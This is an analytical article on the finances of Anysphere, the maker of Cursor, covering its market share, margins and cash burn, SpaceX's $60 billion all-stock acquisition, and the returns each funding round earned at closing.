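Payment data is ambiguous. Ramp, a corporate-card company whose founders include an investor in Anysphere's Series A, tracks which vendors its business customers pay. In September 2026, it found that 95% of companies with a vendor in its "AI Coding Tools" category used Cursor, down one percentage point in a year. A share that high suggests the category leaves out Anthropic and OpenAI, whose coding tools come with broader subscriptions. The Decoder reported that in Ramp's wider AI index, the share of companies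 paying Anthropic had quadrupled in a year, to 34.4% in April. That index counts whether a company pays a supplier, not how much it pays. The 95% figure is also a share of companies, so it could show little change even if Cursor's share of spending fell steeply because businesses kept a few Cursor seats and moved the rest of their budgets to Claude Code.

GitHub data looks worse for Cursor. Claude Code accounted for 83% of the public code changes that Amplifying (2026) could attribute to an agent as of 1 December 2026. But Amplifying warns that it counts different agents' output in different units. The measure also misses private company code, presumably the source of most of Cursor's business revenue, and code that developers write with Cursor's help but submit without any sign that they used it.

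PitchBook, a provider of data on private companies, published an analyst note on 23 April 2026. In the note, *SpaceX x Cursor*, Granda (2026) directed most of his criticism at SpaceX and its AI business. He judged Cursor the "clear winner" of the agreement between the two companies and called a price of 30 times revenue "rich but not irrational". He based that multiple on annualized revenue of $2 billion, and using the March figure would have lowered it to 22. His main worry about Cursor was that a buyer with its own models would end users' freedom to choose among suppliers, which he considered Cursor's best protection against rivals.

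Martin Casado, an Andreessen Horowitz partner who sat on Anysphere's board, gave the bluntest defense. He told Garfinkle (2026), in *The rise and uncertain future of $29 billion AI coding startup Cursor*, that nothing in Cursor's numbers suggested "anything but total success right now". He had a case on revenue but not on margins, because Anysphere had lost 23 cents on every dollar of sales in a quarter that ended less than two months before the interview appeared in March. His firm also had a financial interest in persuading people, since it owned a stake in Anysphere whose value depended on their confidence in the company.

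Garfinkle reported that 67% of the Fortune 500 used Cursor. By June the company was claiming 60%, so the figure is imprecise, and it doesn't distinguish a company-wide contract from a handful of subscriptions. The share of revenue from large companies is more useful. Sacra estimates it at about 60%. That is roughly consistent with Reuters's June report of $2.6 billion in annualized business revenue, out of a total that Sacra estimated at $4 billion for May. Under metered contracts, heavy use by these customers produces revenue instead of losses, but it can also strain their budgets. According to VentureBeat, Uber spent its entire 2026 AI budget in four months, largely on Claude Code and Cursor.

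Whether Anysphere's $29.3 billion Series D valuation was fair depended mostly on where its gross margin would settle. By March, revenue had grown enough that this valuation was 11 times annualized revenue, down from 29. At a 5% gross margin, $2.7 billion in annualized revenue would have left $135 million a year for all other expenses, and the valuation would have been more than 200 times gross profit. At a 75% margin, it would have been about 14 times gross profit. Investors who paid the Series D price therefore needed Composer to work or suppliers to cut their prices, in addition to revenue growth.

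### How much of the money was left

SpaceX's prospectus shows that Anysphere had $3.1 billion in assets on 31 January 2026, including $2.7 billion in cash, and $550 million in liabilities, according to *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value* (Nordqvist, 2026). Anysphere had raised about $3.4 billion since its founding, so its cash equaled roughly 80% of that amount.

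Anysphere had barely needed its earlier rounds to cover losses. Dotan reported cash reserves of around $1 billion in August 2025, when the company had raised just under $1.1 billion in total. It went into Series D with most of its Series C money unspent. Spending then rose sharply. Series D's $2.3 billion would have brought the August balance to $3.3 billion, but about $2.7 billion remained in January, a difference of about $600 million. If $320 million of the round went to shareholders selling existing stock, as Forge's share count might suggest, Anysphere itself used nearer $280 million. Either way, it was using roughly $50 million to $100 million a month. At those rates, $2.7 billion would have lasted between two and four and a half years.

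A cash balance doesn't show whether Anysphere made a profit. Customers who pay for a year in advance add to cash before the company has served them, and bills from model providers don't reduce cash until it pays them. Prepayments and unpaid bills would both appear among the $550 million of liabilities, but Nordqvist gives no breakdown. Buying another company or computer equipment uses cash without producing an equal loss that month. The leaked gross margin is better evidence, and it suggests a substantial loss in the quarter that ended on the balance sheet date.

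Anysphere was nevertheless in talks in April to raise another $2 billion or more at a valuation of about $50 billion. That price is hard to reconcile with Bao's description of a company that had repeatedly struggled to raise money. One possible explanation is that Thrive and Andreessen Horowitz, the firms reported to be leading the round, already owned shares, so their willingness to pay was little evidence of demand from new investors. With $2.7 billion in the bank three months earlier, Anysphere did not need the money to stay open. It probably wanted to train its own models, as it had with much of the Series D money.

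## The sale to SpaceX and what each round's investors received

The $2 billion round that Andreessen Horowitz and Thrive were discussing in April 2026, at a valuation of about $50 billion, never closed. Business Chief's *SpaceX Agrees to Acquire Cursor for US$60bn* gives $50 billion as the valuation in Cursor's "most recent funding round" in one place but describes only talks in another. The share list in SpaceX's *Form 8-K* (2026), the securities filing that contains the merger agreement, confirms that the round didn't close, because it shows no series of Anysphere preferred stock after Series D as of 18 April.

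### The April option

On 19 April, Anysphere gave SpaceX an exclusive option to buy the whole company for $60 billion, which the companies announced on 21 April. If SpaceX chose not to buy, it would pay Anysphere $10 billion for their joint work. The companies signed a computing agreement the same day. Nordqvist reports that under this agreement SpaceX supplied computing power for training models, while Anysphere contributed staff, datasets, prompts, workflows and code.

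Either outcome was better for Anysphere than the round. If $50 billion was the post-money valuation, the new investors would have owned 4% of the company, and the existing holders' shares would have been worth $48 billion on paper. A sale at $60 billion offered those holders 25% more. The $10 billion alternative was five times what the round would have raised and nearly three times what Anysphere had ever raised, and the company would get it without selling any shares. Anysphere also wanted the round's money largely for computing power, which SpaceX could provide directly from Colossus, its AI supercomputer.

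In April, SpaceX could still decline to buy Anysphere, so the 100% premium over the valuation of five months earlier was not guaranteed, although Granda described it that way. If SpaceX had declined, Anysphere would have received $10 billion, but SpaceX, a competitor in AI models, would have spent months working with its data and staff.

In February, SpaceX had acquired xAI, Musk's AI company, which develops the Grok models. Granda thought Grok was lagging behind its rivals and that Cursor's coding data and engineers could help. In its prospectus, SpaceX argued that coding is useful for training because it produces structured information and fast feedback. A program usually runs or fails within seconds. SpaceX's AI division was also spending far more than it earned, with revenue of $2.56 billion and capital expenditure of $15.83 billion in the second quarter of 2026. This made a product that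 businesses already paid for attractive.

The fixed price of $60 billion favored SpaceX as time passed, because Anysphere's revenue kept growing. The price was 22 times revenue on the March figure and 15 times on Sacra's estimate for May.

### How $60 billion became SpaceX shares

SpaceX exercised the option and signed the merger agreement on 16 June, days after its IPO. The Next Web's *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official, days after its record IPO* calls that IPO the largest stock market listing in history. The shareholders' vote was close to a formality, as Anysphere had begun collecting written support from holders in April. The agreement gave it 48 hours to deliver majority approval.

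SpaceX also agreed to pay Anysphere $10 billion if SpaceX broke the agreement or failed to close the deal, and $4 billion if competition authorities blocked it. The companies agreed to treat 85% of either fee as deferred payment for Anysphere's services under the computing agreement, so $8.5 billion of the $10 billion would be for services and $1.5 billion would be a breakup fee.

Two divisions determined what each Anysphere shareholder received:

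value of one Anysphere share = $60 billion ÷ fully diluted shares

SpaceX shares per Anysphere share = that value ÷ SpaceX's average price

The fully diluted count includes shares that employees may receive later. On 18 April Anysphere had 20.8 million common shares, 19.4 million preferred shares, and 6.8 million shares underlying stock options and restricted stock units (RSUs), which are promises of shares that employees earn over time. The total of 47.07 million makes each share worth about $1,275. Common and preferred shares converted at the same rate. The preferred holders' right to be repaid first had no value at this price, because they all received more by taking their share of the $60 billion.

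SpaceX's average price came from the seven trading days before closing, weighted by trading volume. Nordqvist gives the resulting share numbers from the closing filing of 14 August:

| What Anysphere's holders had | SpaceX shares |
|---|---|
| Common and preferred stock | 389,289,254 |
| Vested RSUs, before tax withholding | 1,752,426 |
| Unvested RSUs | about 29.1 million |
| Options | about 44.4 million |
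| Total | about 464.5 million |

Dividing $60 billion by the total gives an average SpaceX price of about $129, or 9.9 SpaceX shares for each Anysphere share.

SpaceX's stock closed at its record high of $211.39 on the day the companies signed the merger agreement, according to Carter (2026) in *Spacex IPO Lockup Expiration Date*. At that price, $60 billion would have been 284 million shares. By mid-August the price had fallen by almost two-fifths, so SpaceX had to give 64% more shares to deliver the same value. The formula protected Anysphere's holders from the fall by diluting the stakes of SpaceX's existing shareholders.

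That protection ended at closing. Anysphere's former holders then had a fixed number of SpaceX shares, so each $10 change in the share price changed the shares' total value by about $4.6 billion. The holders received cash only for fractions of a share.

On closing day, the 391 million shares issued for stock and vested RSUs were worth about $50.5 billion. The rest of the $60 billion was in awards that employees had yet to earn or exercise. The agreement counted each option as a full share, with no deduction for its exercise price, so the options were worth less than their part of the $60 billion.

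### Employee awards and limits on selling

Unvested RSUs became SpaceX RSUs with the same vesting schedule. Options also kept their vesting schedules, but the number of shares was multiplied by the exchange rate and the exercise price was divided by it. For example, an option to buy one Anysphere share for $100 became an option to buy about 9.9 SpaceX shares at a little over $10 each, so the employee would still pay about $100 in total.

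Before the merger, some employees who already owned their shares had to sign "revest agreements", which could require them to earn some of those shares again by staying after the sale. Companies commonly use these agreements to keep key staff, according to Benzinga's *Why Did SpaceX Buy Cursor?* (2026). The names of the people who signed, the amounts and the length of the new vesting schedules are not public.

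Former Anysphere holders also faced a lock-up, a period in which they could not sell their shares. The merger agreement leaves its length to a form that SpaceX omitted from the public filing. The shares were also unregistered. US securities rules normally make holders of such stock wait six months to sell, in this case until mid-February 2027, unless the company registers the shares for resale sooner. The merger agreement mentions a resale registration, so some holders may have been able to sell earlier.

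### The return on each round

The published round sizes and valuations give an upper limit on each round's return, assuming that all the money bought new shares and that Anysphere issued no others. Series A investors bought 15% of the company for $60 million. Anysphere then sold 4% in Series B, which reduced the Series A stake to 96% of its previous size, or 14.4% of the company. Selling 9.1% in Series C and 7.8% in Series D reduced the stake to 13.1% and then 12.1%. At $60 billion, 12.1% is worth $7.2 billion, or 121 times the original investment.

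| Investors in | Stake bought | After Series B | After Series C | After Series D | Value at $60 billion | Upper limit on return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series A | 15.0% | 14.4% | 13.1% | 12.1% | $7.2 billion | 121 times |
| Series B | 4.0% | | 3.7% | 3.4% | $2.0 billion | 19 times |
| Series C | 9.1% | | | 8.4% | $5.0 billion | 5.6 times |
| Series D | 7.8% | | | | $4.7 billion | 2.0 times |

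Anysphere did issue other shares, and the counts in the merger agreement include them, so dividing $1,275 by the price each investor paid gives a better estimate. It is still approximate because the counts date from April and Anysphere could grant more awards before August. The last two columns below use SpaceX's closing price on 4 December and a much lower valuation of SpaceX by the investment research firm Morningstar.

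| Investors in | Price per share | Return at closing | At $132.01 per SpaceX share | At $62 per SpaceX share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series A | $12.51 | 102 times | 104 times | 49 times |
| Series B | $69.92 | 18.2 times | 18.6 times | 8.8 times |
| Series C | $233.97 | 5.4 times | 5.6 times | 2.6 times |
| Series D | $630.13 | 2.0 times | 2.1 times | 0.97 times |

The longer investors had owned their shares, the more they lost to these extra share issues. Series A investors lost about a sixth of the theoretical maximum, while Series D investors lost almost nothing.

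The agreement also helps explain the $320 million gap in Forge's figures for Series D. SpaceX's filing lists 3.71 million Series D shares, which come to $2.33 billion at $630.13 each, so Forge's count was probably incomplete and Anysphere probably received the whole amount. If so, the higher estimate of Anysphere's spending before the sale, about $100 million a month, is more likely.

Seed investors earned a far larger return, though the price they paid is inferred. The agreement lists two series of seed stock. If the $8 million seed round bought the 3.55 million shares of the first series, investors paid about $2.25 a share, which is close to the price implied by Forge's $59.1 million seed valuation. Each dollar would then have become about $566 at closing. The earlier $3 million probably became the 1.7 million shares of the second series, but those investors may have paid several different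 prices.

The preferred stock was worth about $24.7 billion at closing, and investors had put in roughly $3.4 billion. The rounds through Series B raised about 5% of that money but accounted for 61% of the preferred stock's value. The other $35 billion or so of the purchase price was for common shares and employee awards, most of them presumably held by the founders and staff.

### Which investors owned how much

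Andreessen Horowitz reportedly owned about 10% of Anysphere, a stake that would have been worth $6 billion at closing. This is plausible because the firm bought shares in all four rounds from Series A through Series D, and a 10% stake would be 4.7 million shares, or a third of those sold in these rounds. The firm probably could not have reached 10% through Series A alone, because it shared that round with Thrive, OpenAI and several individuals, and all the shares sold in the round made up 10.8% of the company by April 2026.

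SpaceX's filing does not name Anysphere's shareholders, so the other firms' stakes are harder to estimate. Thrive led Series B and C and bought in the other two rounds, which could have given it a stake comparable to Andreessen Horowitz's. Accel first invested in Series C, so most or all of its shares returned between two and five and a half times their cost. Benchmark's only known purchase was in Series B. That round's shares were worth $1.9 billion in total, and Thrive, as the lead, probably took the largest part.

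BoxGroup invested $750,000 in 2022, more than a year before the seed round. At the seed price, that would have bought about 333,000 shares, worth $425 million at closing. BoxGroup probably paid less per share by investing that early, so its stake was likely worth more, provided it had not sold any.

The size of the OpenAI Startup Fund's stake is not public. Every $1 million it put into the seed round would have been worth about $566 million at closing. The whole first series of seed stock would have been worth about $4.5 billion, but the fund shared that round with angels and other firms, so it held only part of that stock. Any gain on the fund's stake belongs to its outside partners, not to OpenAI, whose own shares came from the Series A.

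### What the shares are worth now

SpaceX's stock closed at $132.01 on 4 December. At that price, the full 464.5 million shares are worth $61.3 billion, about 2% more than when the sale closed. The 391 million that SpaceX issued outright are worth $51.6 billion.

These are paper gains. The companies structured the merger as a tax-free reorganization, in which shareholders generally owe US income tax only when they sell the new stock. A venture fund may pass its SpaceX shares to its own investors instead of selling them, and SpaceX promised to cooperate with such transfers. The fund would then record a successful exit without anyone receiving cash. It is not known how much SpaceX stock former Anysphere holders have sold since August.

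Selling a large stake could lower SpaceX's share price. On one day in October, about 1.3 billion SpaceX shares came out of lock-up and the stock fell about 9%. Carter expects up to 797.6 million more to become free to sell on 8 December. Another 7.8 billion, including all of Musk's, stay locked up into 2027. Carter does not give a separate figure for the shares that went to Anysphere's holders.

SpaceX also may not be worth its market price, which Carter puts at almost 85 times an estimate of its annual profit after tax. Morningstar's *SpaceX* put fair value at $62 a share and argued that the market was assuming every one of the company's projects would succeed. It considered the Cursor purchase roughly neutral for SpaceX's value and cut its estimate by only $1 a share as a result. At $62, Anysphere's holders would have stock worth $28.8 billion, and Series D investors would have slightly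 less than they paid. That is one firm's valuation, and its best case after the deal was $169. But with a range that wide, Series D investors who can't yet sell can't be sure of doubling their money.

### OpenAI's notice and the Grok name

After the sale, OpenAI gave notice that it would end Cursor's access to its models on 12 November 2026, but it has since extended the deadline. By ending access, OpenAI would risk losing a customer that was among its five largest at the start of the year. But keeping that customer now meant selling to SpaceX, which had bought Cursor partly to compete more directly with OpenAI and Anthropic, as Verdict (2026) reported.

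The merger agreement suggests that both sides foresaw the problem in April. SpaceX could refuse to close if Anysphere's business deteriorated badly enough, but not if the deal itself harmed relationships with suppliers or "business or model partners". SpaceX thus took on the risk that a model supplier would leave because of the deal.

On 30 November SpaceX renamed the Cursor app Grok Build. SpaceX says other companies' models will remain available, but the app is now named after one supplier's models, which makes Granda's worry about users losing their choice easier to understand. SpaceX has a reason to keep offering the other models, because developers who want Claude or GPT can get them elsewhere, and many had already moved to Claude Code.

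Still, SpaceX can only promise to offer its rivals' models, and those rivals decide whether to sell them. OpenAI's notice is the best evidence so far that users could have fewer models to choose from, whatever SpaceX wants. SpaceX also has a financial reason to favor Grok, because it saves money when Grok handles a request instead of an outside model, as Anysphere did with Composer. It could keep offering every outside model and still move most users to Grok through default settings and prices. The share of requests that go to outside models would be a better test of the promise than the list of models on offer, but SpaceX does not publish that share.

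Anysphere's former investors have less at stake in Cursor's success than they did before August, because their returns now depend mostly on SpaceX's rockets, satellites and data centers. If Cursor lost half of its $60 billion value, the loss would be less than 2% of SpaceX's market value of about $1.8 trillion.
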